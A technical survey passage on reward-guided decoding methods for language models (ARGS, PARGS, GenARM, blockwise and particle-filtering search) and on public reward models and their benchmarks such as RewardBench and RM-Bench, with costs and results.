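ARGS isn't designed to estimate any of these values. Its reward model was trained on finished answers, and Rashid and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that such training can leave the prefix scores at any value, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of finished answers.

Their extreme case is a reward model that gives every unfinished answer a score of zero and every finished answer the correct score. This model fits the preference data perfectly. But ARGS would add β times zero to every candidate's score until the last token, so the reward model would have no effect until the rest of the answer was already written.

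This is a theorem about what the loss determines. It doesn't show that real reward models behave so badly, because the same weights score prefixes and finished answers, and an insult in the first sentence may well lower the score at once. How much of this carries over is an empirical question. Rashid and colleagues made a small check with 40 pairs of summaries, ten at each of four lengths. Two people chose the more promising of each pair, and the authors compared these choices with the reward model's:

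| Share of each summary shown | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

The sample is very small, with only ten pairs per row, minus any ties. But Nikulkov's larger test supports the same conclusion, since seven reward models did hardly better than guessing when they were given only the first halves of answers.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) appears to report the opposite. With a DeBERTa reward model and 50 prompts, the correlation between the scores of partial and finished answers was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Both results can be true, because a correlation over 50 different prompts can come partly from the prompts themselves, if some get higher scores whatever the answer. That part of the correlation doesn't help in choosing between two continuations of the same prompt. Prefixes that contain most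 of an answer will also tend to score like the whole answer. Steering depends on telling apart near-identical prefixes early on, and the pairwise tests are better evidence of that ability.

### Training on prefixes

The remedy in the 2024 paper is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling) cuts both answers in a preference pair to the same length $i$, assumes that the prefix of the preferred answer is the better one, and applies the usual loss:

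$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_c^{1:i}) - r(x, y_r^{1:i})\big)$$

Here $y_c^{1:i}$ and $y_r^{1:i}$ are the first $i$ tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. Training on prefixes of every length would take a lot of compute, so the authors drew a random subset, with 1.5 to 2 times as many prefixes as full examples. Decoding then works as in the sampling version of ARGS.

Yang and Klein used the same kind of inherited label for attributes, and it is often wrong for a single pair. If two summaries are equally good until one invents a fact in its last sentence, every earlier prefix of that summary is still labeled worse. With enough data, these errors average out. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores equals the log odds that an answer starting with the first prefix beats an answer starting with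 the second. When the two prefixes are identical, their scores cancel and the pair has no effect on training.

These odds, however, depend on how the answers in the dataset happen to continue. The 2025 paper, largely by the same people, gives a counterexample. The best answer to a prompt begins with prefix P, but so do two poor ones. A mediocre answer begins with Q. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best answer beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the poor ones. P therefore wins only one of three comparisons against Q, so the trained model scores P log 2, or about 0.69, below Q. Steering then favors Q, even though only P can lead to the best answer.

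The objection to avoiding P matters mostly when β is high. Avoiding P would be sensible if the generator also continued P badly two times out of three and nobody steered it after that. But the frequencies come from the dataset, whose answers may have been written by quite different models, and the steering does continue. In 2025, Rashid and colleagues proposed giving a prefix the score of its best possible continuation, and trained for this by requiring each prefix's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. This can overrate a prefix instead, because the best continuation may be very unlikely, and because the highest-scoring of a huge number of answers is especially likely to be one that the reward model scores too high by mistake.

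More recently, Nikulkov added two penalties to the ordinary loss, one on the squared difference between each prefix's score and the finished answer's score, and one on the squared difference between the scores of neighbouring prefixes. Accuracy on the first halves of answers rose to between 58 and 89 percent, depending on the underlying language model, with the two largest models reaching almost 89 percent. Accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. This method trains the scores to predict the average final score, the first row of the table of substitutes above. Nikulkov used the models for reinforcement learning and for finding errors in reasoning, so whether they also steer generation better has not yet been tested.

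### How well PARGS worked

The 2024 paper compares PARGS with ARGS and with best-of-10 on three tasks. The models were small even for the time: GPT-2 Large wrote the summaries, Llama-2-7b the dialogue, and Zephyr-7B the answers to UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. The reward models were versions of DeBERTa for the first two tasks and the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 for the third. A separate reward model, trained on finished answers, scored 100 outputs per method:

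| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Most of the standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3. Scores in different columns have nothing to do with one another.

On summaries, PARGS clearly beat ARGS and scored slightly higher than best-of-10. On dialogue and UltraFeedback, best-of-10 scored about one point higher than PARGS. GPT-4's judgments followed the same pattern. PARGS won 55 percent of its comparisons with best-of-10 on summaries, but only 36 percent on dialogue (with 11 percent ties) and 29 percent on UltraFeedback (with 19 percent ties).

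The comparison of PARGS with ARGS also mixes two changes, because PARGS trains on prefixes and also samples tokens, while ARGS picks them greedily. A greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06 on summaries, so prefix training accounts for a gain of about 0.5 there and sampling for another 0.3. On dialogue, greedy PARGS scored −0.97, the same as ARGS, so prefix training made no measurable difference. The sampling version's lead over ARGS on dialogue was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

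A fourth test was English-to-German translation, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as both generator and reward model. The preferred answer in each training pair was a translation that someone had corrected. ARGS scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, below the 31.7 of plain greedy decoding. Greedy PARGS scored 33.2. These results are consistent with untrained prefix scores misleading the generator, but the paper gives a margin of about 3.5 points on each figure, so the test can't establish that they do.

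These results are from 2024, on models that were modest even then, and they shouldn't decide what anyone does with a current model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as a baseline, with k = 25 and β set to 0.5 or 1.

### What steering costs

The argument for using PARGS instead of best-of-10 is that it adds less computation. Rashid and colleagues estimate that steering with k = 10 adds 4.3 times the generator's own computation when DeBERTa guides GPT-2 Large, and 0.47 times when it guides Llama-2-7b. Best-of-10 always adds 9 times the generator's computation.

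The first two figures follow from the models' parameter counts if, as Deng and Raffel assume, a model uses two operations per parameter for each token it processes. DeBERTa-v3-large has about 302 million parameters outside its vocabulary table, GPT-2 Large about 708 million and Llama-2-7b about 6.4 billion. With ten candidates, the reward model therefore uses 10 × 302/708 = 4.3 times as many operations as GPT-2 Large, and 10 × 302/6,400 = 0.47 times as many as Llama-2-7b. This estimate counts only one new token per candidate for the reward model, which is correct only if the reward model can store and reuse its computation for the rest of the prefix.

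Unlike GPT-2, DeBERTa cannot reuse its computation for earlier tokens when a new token is added. He, Liu and colleagues trained this descendant of BERT to fill in masked words using the text on both sides (*DeBERTa*, 2020). Each token's vector depends on the tokens after it, so adding a token changes all the earlier vectors. Krause and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that a BERT-type classifier has to recompute the earlier positions for every candidate token.

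Take a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 100. A candidate prefix, with its prompt, is then about 150 tokens long on average, and DeBERTa has to read all of it ten times per step. Best-of-10 needs a correction as well, because the figure of 9 leaves out the scoring of the ten finished answers. Counting both gives roughly the following extra computation, as a multiple of what the generator spends on writing one answer:

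| | Llama-2-7b | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, as estimated in the paper | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| Steering, with every prefix reread | 70 | 640 |
| Best-of-10, as estimated in the paper | 9 | 9 |
| Best-of-10, with scoring | 10 | 18 |

The order reverses. With this reward model, steering takes several times more arithmetic than best-of-10, and longer texts make it worse.

Generation time grows less than the amount of arithmetic, because a graphics processor can read 150 tokens in one pass almost as fast as one and can handle the ten candidates together, while the generator has to write its tokens one after another. Khanov and colleagues measured only 1.9 times the generation time of greedy decoding for ARGS with k = 10, using small left-to-right reward models. But the delay can also be substantial. In the 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues report 19.4 seconds per summary for existing steering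 methods, compared with 2.99 seconds for their own reward model, which scores every possible next token in a single call.

The paper's estimates would hold for a small left-to-right reward model with stored vectors. If the reward model is as large as the generator, scoring ten candidates takes ten extra passes per token, even with stored vectors.

### GenARM and rewards for single tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, remove both the cost of scoring candidates one by one and the problem of undetermined prefixes by changing what a reward model is. Theirs is an ordinary language model, with a probability $\pi(v \mid x, s)$ for every next token, and the reward of an answer is the log probability it assigns to the whole text:

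$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses the same preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss on these sums, with a scaling constant. In decoding, one pass through each model is enough to reweight the entire vocabulary:

$$q(v \mid x, s) \propto p(v \mid x, s)\; \pi(v \mid x, s)^{\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues show that requiring the reward to be a log probability, which can never be positive, does not seriously restrict it. Subtracting $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$, where $z$ runs over all answers, turns any reward function into the log of a probability distribution. The amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, and preference data don't determine such offsets anyway.

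This form also determines the prefix scores. Next-token probabilities must sum to 1 at every step, so the token rewards follow from the rewards of all finished answers. In practice, a dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the network has to generalise to the rest.

The decoding formula does not fully avoid the sum over continuations, however. The tilted distribution $p^*$ has a single constant $Z(x)$ for the whole answer, while the formula rescales the probabilities at every step by a factor that varies with the prefix, so its answers generally follow a somewhat different distribution. The paper's theorem establishes which target distributions this kind of reward can express, but not that sampling token by token produces them.

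GenARM nevertheless performed much better than ARGS. On 300 dialogue prompts with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA generator, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses 65 percent of the time and ARGS's 26 percent. Against the same generator fine-tuned on the preference data with direct preference optimisation, which changes the model's weights, GenARM won 48 percent of comparisons and lost 45 percent, while ARGS won 24 percent and lost 71 percent. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens and ARGS took 7.7, so the saving in computation barely reduced the running time.

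In a second experiment, reward models with 7 billion parameters guided generators of 7, 13 and 70 billion. On 805 prompts, GenARM did better than best-of-16 at every size, and it recovered more than 70 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning the largest generator. The comparison is reasonably fair, since both reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same data, but it doesn't test best-of-n beyond n = 16. ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer. The earlier tests were unlikely to reveal this failure because they had a limit of 128 tokens.

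A system can combine several such reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, by raising each model's probabilities to a separate power and multiplying the results. A user can then change the balance by adjusting the exponents, without retraining. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) develop this use further.

GenARM can't use most public reward models, because they return a single number for a finished answer. A user has to train a new model, which should share the generator's vocabulary so that the two sets of probabilities line up. The new model may also be less accurate. Nikulkov tested a close relative that builds its reward from token log probabilities in a similar way. Given only the first half of each answer, it picked the better answer 74 to 80 percent of the time, far more often than standard reward models did. Given finished answers, it picked the better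 one 78 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 94 percent for the standard models. This kind of reward model is therefore better suited to steering generation than to choosing among finished answers.

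## Steering by block, sentence and resampling, 2023 to 2026

A reward model that scores individual tokens poorly may score whole sentences more accurately. Several methods therefore generate a block of text, score it and decide whether to keep it before generating more. They catch a bad opening sooner than best-of-n and need far fewer scores than token-level steering. They differ mainly in how they score an unfinished answer and in how many prefixes they keep.

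### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a separate model to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The quantity it learns is the value of a prefix, meaning the average final reward if the generator $p$ finishes the answer without help:

$$V(s) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, s)\, r(x, sz)$$

They trained this prefix scorer in two ways. The first lets the generator write complete answers, scores each one, and trains every prefix to predict the final score. The second uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later:

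$$V(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid x, s)\, V(sv)$$

If the generator continues with "read" (value 2) 60 percent of the time and "drink" (value −1) 40 percent, the prefix's value is the weighted average, 0.8. Training pushes each prediction towards this average and sets the value of a finished answer to its reward. The second method can learn from answers that other models wrote, but it still needs the generator's next-token probabilities.

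A trained scorer can guide generation token by token or block by block. The token form adds a multiple of $V(sv)$ to the log probability of each candidate token $v$, as in ARGS. The block form samples K continuations of M tokens each, appends the one with the highest value and repeats. A user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-n shows nothing until all n answers are complete.

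The value of a partial text depends on how the generator continues it, so in principle a new generator should get a new scorer. A strong model may write a good continuation of an opening that a weak model usually continues badly. Mudgal and colleagues nevertheless used scorers trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model with two larger PaLM 2 models, without retraining, and the results were about as good as best-of-n. It probably helped that the models belong to one family.

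Blockwise selection did best when the reward was the length of the answer. Choosing among K = 6 blocks at a time, it reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Its divergence is at most the number of blocks times the best-of-n formula with n = K, so three choices among 6 blocks can produce a divergence of up to 2.9 nats, the same as the formula gives for one choice among 50 answers. Choosing repeatedly is efficient because three rounds of 6 blocks use as many tokens as 6 answers but select among 216 possible combinations.

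Length is an unusually easy reward to predict, though. With reward models trained on preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, the token form barely improved on the baselines. The block form improved a lot but did not match best-of-n at the same KL divergence, and the same was true for summaries. One likely reason is that the scorer is less accurate than the reward model it imitates. On finished answers from a test set, the reward model identified the preferred answer 71 percent of the time, while both kinds of scorer did so only 63 percent of the time.

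### Choosing sentence by sentence

A simpler approach skips the value function and applies a reward model at natural stopping points. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, did this for models that describe images. Their loop is short:

1. Sample k candidates for the next sentence from the current prefix.
2. Score the prefix with each candidate attached.
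3. Append the candidate with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the description ends.

The score combines two rewards. The first, $r_{hal}$, penalises objects that are not in the picture, and comes from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs. The second, $r_{rec}$, estimates what share of the objects in the picture the text mentions, using an object detector and no preference data. The user sets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

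$$s = w\, r_{hal} + (1-w)\, r_{rec}$$

A Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero or range, so adding it to a proportion makes little sense. To address this, Mañas and colleagues added two penalties to the usual training loss, based on how far the chosen answer's score is from 1 and how far the rejected answer's score is from 0. Adding a constant to every score changes these penalties but not the Bradley-Terry loss, so the penalties largely fix the offset.

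With k = 30, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave these results on photographs from the COCO collection:

| Method | Mentioned objects that are not in the image | Objects in the image that the text mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

At w = 0.25, the method halved the rate of invented objects without reducing coverage. These figures come from the benchmark's own object counts, so they are better evidence of quality than a higher reward would be. The same reward models also worked on two newer generators without retraining, but the gains were smaller because those generators invented fewer objects to begin with.

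Choosing among 5 candidates at every sentence led to fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 complete descriptions, and required generating only about a sixth as much text. Scoring less often made the results worse. With k = 30 candidates, a description took 14.8 seconds on average, compared with 1.35 seconds for greedy decoding. Because the candidates run in parallel, generating about 30 times as much text took only 11 times as long.

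### Deciding where to cut

Most text doesn't divide as neatly as image captions, and a block of fixed length can end in the middle of a phrase. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, let the generator's own uncertainty mark the boundaries. A language model is usually confident within a phrase and less so at the start of the next. Their method, CARDS, computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step,

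$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, s) \log p(v \mid x, s)$$

and ends the segment when H passes a threshold, or after a maximum length such as 32 tokens. Li and colleagues found that ordinary reward models judged prefixes more accurately when they cut them this way than when they cut at fixed lengths. This may explain part of the difference from Nikulkov's results, in which reward models did little better than guessing on the first halves of answers.

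CARDS then considers one segment at a time instead of ranking several. If the prefix with the new segment scores $r$ and the current target is $\tau$, it accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\big(1,\ e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}\big)$$

In CARDS, a smaller β makes the acceptance rule stricter. With a target of 5 and β = 0.5, CARDS always accepts a segment that scores 5 or more, and accepts one that scores 4 about 14 percent of the time. After rejecting a segment, it samples another from the same point in the answer. The target rises steadily through the answer, from slightly above the score of the prompt alone to a chosen final value.

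Unlike ranking, this rule depends on the free offset in the scores, so the same final target could be easy to reach for one prompt and nearly impossible for another. Starting from the prompt's own score only partly corrects for this.

Li and colleagues counted model calls per answer on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA generator:

| Method | Generator calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 answers |
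|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| Token-level steering with 40 candidates | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

CARDS made about a third as many generator calls as best-of-20, so it does save computation. The time saving is less certain. Both methods took about 55 milliseconds per generator call, which suggests that best-of-20 generated its answers one after another, although it can generate them in parallel. CARDS is harder to run in batches because its segments end at unpredictable points, as the paper acknowledges.

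GPT-4 also rated the CARDS answers higher than the best-of-20 answers (6.28 versus 5.80). With a Mistral generator, the steering reward model's score rose much more, from 7.6 to 12.5, but GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. Most of that increase in reward evidently had little to do with the qualities that raise GPT-4's ratings.

### Keeping several prefixes alive

The methods so far commit to one prefix after every block. If the reward model misjudges an early block, the better opening is gone. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, keeps a group of prefixes and lets them compete over several rounds. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Applied to text, it works as follows:

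1. Start N empty answers to the same prompt.
2. Let the generator add a block to each.
3. Give each prefix a weight according to its reward.
4. If a few prefixes hold most of the weight, draw N prefixes at random in proportion to the weights. Heavy prefixes tend to be copied and light ones tend to disappear. Then make the weights equal again.
5. Return to step 2 until the answers are complete.

To aim at the tilted distribution $p^*$ of the previous section, the weight for a new block should depend on the change in score, from $r(s_{old})$ to $r(s_{new})$:

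$$w = e^{\beta\,[r(s_{new}) - r(s_{old})]}$$

Take four prefixes, A to D, with β = 1 and a starting score of 0. The scores are invented:

| Prefix | Score after block 1 | Weight | Share of the weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 64% | 2.6 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | 0.3 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 3% | 0.1 |

The usual test for step 4 uses the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It would be 4 if the shares were equal and 1 if one prefix had the entire share. Here it is 2.1, which is below a threshold of 3, so the program resamples. A typical draw keeps A twice, B once and C once.

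Each of the four then gets its own second block. Suppose the two copies of A now score 1.5 and 2.5, B scores 3 and C scores 0.5. The scores have changed by −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 0.5, which gives shares of 5, 15, 65 and 15 percent. B has overtaken A, although keeping only the best block in the first round would have discarded B. B gets more than four times the weight of the better copy of A, despite scoring only half a point more, because the first round already rewarded A by copying it.

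Multiplying the weights from all rounds cancels the intermediate scores, leaving only the final reward and a constant for the prompt. With an unlimited number of prefixes, the finished answers would therefore follow $p^*$ even if the reward model scored unfinished text inaccurately. But inaccurate scores can eliminate every good opening before the final reward has any influence if there are only a few prefixes.

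Researchers have begun to study theoretically how many prefixes are enough. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) relate sampling accuracy to the number of reward evaluations. They give conditions under which the method provably works with a finite number, and a limit that applies to all particle filtering methods. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyses the usual situation, in which a learned approximation replaces the ideal prefix score because the ideal score requires too much computation.

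Most experiments of this kind use process reward models, which grade steps of reasoning. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) is an early example. According to *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), these models are often overconfident about early steps, so one prefix replaces the others and the search becomes almost greedy. The paper proposes keeping the prefixes varied for longer and looking ahead before resampling. Together, these changes improved results at every number of prefixes tested.

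### Looking ahead

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines resampling with a more careful estimate of future reward. Its system keeps 16 prefixes and extends them in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science or 64 for code. After resampling, it tries to replace the last block of each duplicated prefix that has a low reward. It writes two short continuations of each version, old and new, uses them to estimate future reward, and accepts or rejects the replacement on that basis. Exact steering is impossible because it requires a sum over all possible endings. The continuations give a rough estimate of that sum, so no value function has to be trained.

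They tested three 7-billion-parameter generators on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Best-of-n | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
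| The same with look-ahead and replacement | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics (GRPO) | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Across the three generators, look-ahead and replacement added 3 to 9 percentage points on mathematics, 9 to 15 on programming and 4 to 6 on science. But the full method scored slightly below GRPO on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and slightly below plain low-temperature sampling on science with DeepSeek-Math-7B.

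The rewards came from process reward models for mathematics and science, and from unit tests and a syntax check for code; none came from preference training. These signals measure correctness much more directly than a preference score does, so the gains may not carry over to advice or essays.

The comparison with best-of-n is also weaker than it looks. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the token budget on 82 programming tasks, best-of-n levelled off at 73 percent, while their method reached 94 percent at about 144,000 tokens per task. However, best-of-n ranked its answers by the generator's own probability and did not use the unit tests. If it had used them, it would have solved every task for which any sample passed. Sequential Monte Carlo without look-ahead is a fairer baseline because it used the same rewards as their method, and it also levelled off at 73 percent.

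### Searching with finished answers only

Two other methods avoid scoring prefixes, which suits ordinary reward models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, start from the best of four complete answers and revise it 12 times. Each revision picks a random block boundary, keeps the text before it, and has the generator write a new ending. The new answer replaces the old one if it scores higher, or with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ if it scores lower by Δ. In the long run, this procedure also samples from $p^*$. The generator's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the new ending is sampled from them.

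The method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, from 8.8 to 44.5 on the instruction benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 8 billion. Four answers and 12 new endings are about as much text as ten full answers, but the main tests compare the method with ordinary decoding and a likelihood-based search, not with best-of-10. On open-ended tasks, the method took 415 seconds per question with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 21 for ordinary decoding.

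*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) presents AISP, a method that adds random noise to the generator's internal vector from which the last layer computes token scores, with separate noise for each position in the answer. AISP generates 32 complete answers and scores them. It then averages the 32 noise patterns, giving more weight to those that produced high-scoring answers, and centres the next round of noise on that average. After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 answers.

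A direct test compared AISP with best-of-1024, using two public preference-trained reward models, UltraRM-13b and Eurus-RM-7b. AISP reached a higher average reward in all 12 combinations of dataset, generator and reward model. Its gains were smaller and less consistent when GPT-4 judged the results. On one dataset, AISP won more comparisons than it lost in all six cases, by between 1 and 14 percentage points. On the other, it won more in three cases, tied in two and lost narrowly in one. AISP needs access to the generator's internals, and its rounds have to run one after another.

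### How long should a block be?

Suppose an answer has 128 tokens and the system considers 20 candidates at every choice. The costs are then:

| Unit of choice | Tokens the generator writes | Reward-model calls | Earliest point to drop a bad opening | What remains at the last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 128 | 2,560 | Token 1 | 20 versions of the last token |
| Block of 32 tokens | 2,560 | 80 | Token 32 | 20 endings to the same 96 tokens |
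| Whole answer | 2,560 | 20 | Token 128 | 20 independent answers |

Token-level steering generates so little text because one pass of the generator gives the probabilities of all 20 candidates. Sequential Monte Carlo with 20 prefixes takes about as much compute as the method in the middle row but preserves more variety, since it can keep several different openings.

The earlier evidence on prefixes suggests that longer blocks make the score more reliable, but they also delay the rejection of bad openings. The best length differed between experiments. Mudgal and colleagues got worse results as they shortened blocks below 32 tokens, while Mañas and colleagues did best with the shortest unit they tried, a single sentence. The first group compared lengths at the same KL divergence, and the second at the same number of samples. The end of a sentence is also a more natural place to stop than a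 fixed token count.

Early choices seem to matter most. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, the variance of the candidates' scores fell by nearly 46 percent from the first block to the second, and by more than 75 percent by the fourth. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because later candidates share most of their text. The method therefore samples many first blocks and fewer later ones. Using a public DeBERTa reward model and the same amount of compute as best-of-30, it had a higher win rate against unsteered answers than best-of-30 did, as judged by GPT-4.1. Its lead ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points across all eight generators and both harmlessness datasets.

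For the same number of generated tokens, blockwise selection can optimize more strongly against the reward model than best-of-n. Choosing the best of 30 candidates at each of four blocks uses as many tokens as best-of-30, but raises the bound on the KL divergence from 2.4 to 9.7 nats. This helps reconcile the results, because blockwise selection can beat best-of-n at equal computation and still lose to it at equal divergence, as it did for Mudgal and colleagues. In their one test on helpfulness and harmlessness with the number of candidates fixed at four, which used a generator already tuned on preferences, the two methods performed equally well.

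## Choosing among public reward models, 2023 to 2026

The methods in the previous sections work with almost any reward model. Researchers often chose whichever was convenient, such as a small DeBERTa model, UltraRM or a model they had trained themselves. Much better models are now free to download, and nearly all come with benchmark scores. Those scores are a good first guide for best-of-n, but they are less reliable for a particular generator or an unusual kind of prompt.

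### The models

The table lists the main public models that return a single score. The last column gives the base model's licence, which generally also applies to models built on that base. Developers sometimes add their own terms.

| Reward model | Released | Parameters | Base model | Training data | Base model's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 2023 | 0.4 billion | DeBERTa-v3-large | Public comparisons, including WebGPT's | MIT |
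| UltraRM | 2023 | 13 billion | Llama 2 | UltraFeedback (rated by GPT-4) and other public sets | Llama 2 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | Llama 2 Chat | Nectar (ranked by GPT-4) | Llama 2 |
| ArmoRM | 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 | 569,000 rated answers | Llama 3 |
| Skywork-Reward | September 2024 | 8 and 27 billion | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 80,000 selected public pairs | Llama 3.1, Gemma |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 |
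| INF-ORM | 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | Skywork's pairs with added labels | Llama 3.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | July 2025 | 0.6 to 8 billion | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 26 million selected pairs | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3), Llama |
| DRM | September 2026 | 8 billion | Llama 3 | 273,000 pairs or 569,000 rated answers | Llama 3 |

Several of these models share training data. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that Skywork, a Chinese company, trained both of its 2024 models on the same 80,000 pairs. INF-ORM's developers started from a cleaned version of that collection. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), they had GPT-4o label how much better each preferred answer was and used the labels to weight the pairs.

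Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle, which NVIDIA released in 2025, scores how well an answer fulfils a principle written by the user. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes DRM, which draws many possible scores for the same answer. Their average serves as an ordinary score, and their spread indicates how uncertain that score is. A cautious user can rank answers by a low estimate instead of the average, which penalises answers with widely scattered scores.

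### How the tests changed

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was the first public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. It measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers to a prompt higher, where guessing would give 50 percent. The pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning, and some include traps, such as a polished answer to a slightly different question.

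Within a year the best models scored about 95 percent on RewardBench, and it no longer separated them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 public models on RewardBench and newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Of the 20 highest-ranked models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress came from variations on one recipe.

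RM-Bench, also from 2024, tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones regardless of style. Each answer, correct or incorrect, comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the hard ones.

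Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model (version 0.2) got 88.9 percent of the easy comparisons right, 71.9 percent of the normal ones and 42.1 percent of the hard ones. Its result on the hard comparisons is worse than guessing, so attractive formatting often outweighed an error in the content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports almost the same figures (87.6, 70.6 and 42.4) for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on the same pairs. Tripling the model's size evidently did not reduce this weakness. The related bias towards long answers matters even more when reward models evaluate whole language models, a use covered in a later section.

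Pair accuracy also has a more basic limitation, which is that two reward models with the same accuracy can perform differently in best-of-n. Suppose four answers have true ranks 1 to 4, and one reward model swaps the two worst while another swaps the two best. Both get five of the six pairs right, but only the first returns the best answer. RMB and PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), both from 2024, therefore include tests in which the reward model has to find the best answer in a larger group. PPE has two parts, one based on people's votes between chatbot answers and one on tasks whose answers a program can check.

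### RewardBench 2

In June 2025 Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are real chatbot requests that earlier benchmarks had not used. Except in the "ties" set, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to tell apart |
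|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An accurate answer from answers with errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u, from answers that break it |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution from incorrect ones |
| Safety | 450 | A proper refusal from answers that comply |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question from answers that drift away from it |
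| Ties | 102 | All the correct answers from all the incorrect ones |

The total score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one "ties" prompt counts almost five times as much as one "focus" prompt.

The "ties" set consists of questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. Suppose "red" scores 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 1. The gap is 3 and the difference between the correct answers is 1, so the model meets both criteria. If the scores were 9, 4 and 3, the order would still be right, but the gap would be 1 and the difference between the correct answers would be 5. Best-of-n would return a correct color in both cases. Gap sizes matter more for methods that use them directly,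 such as sequential Monte Carlo.

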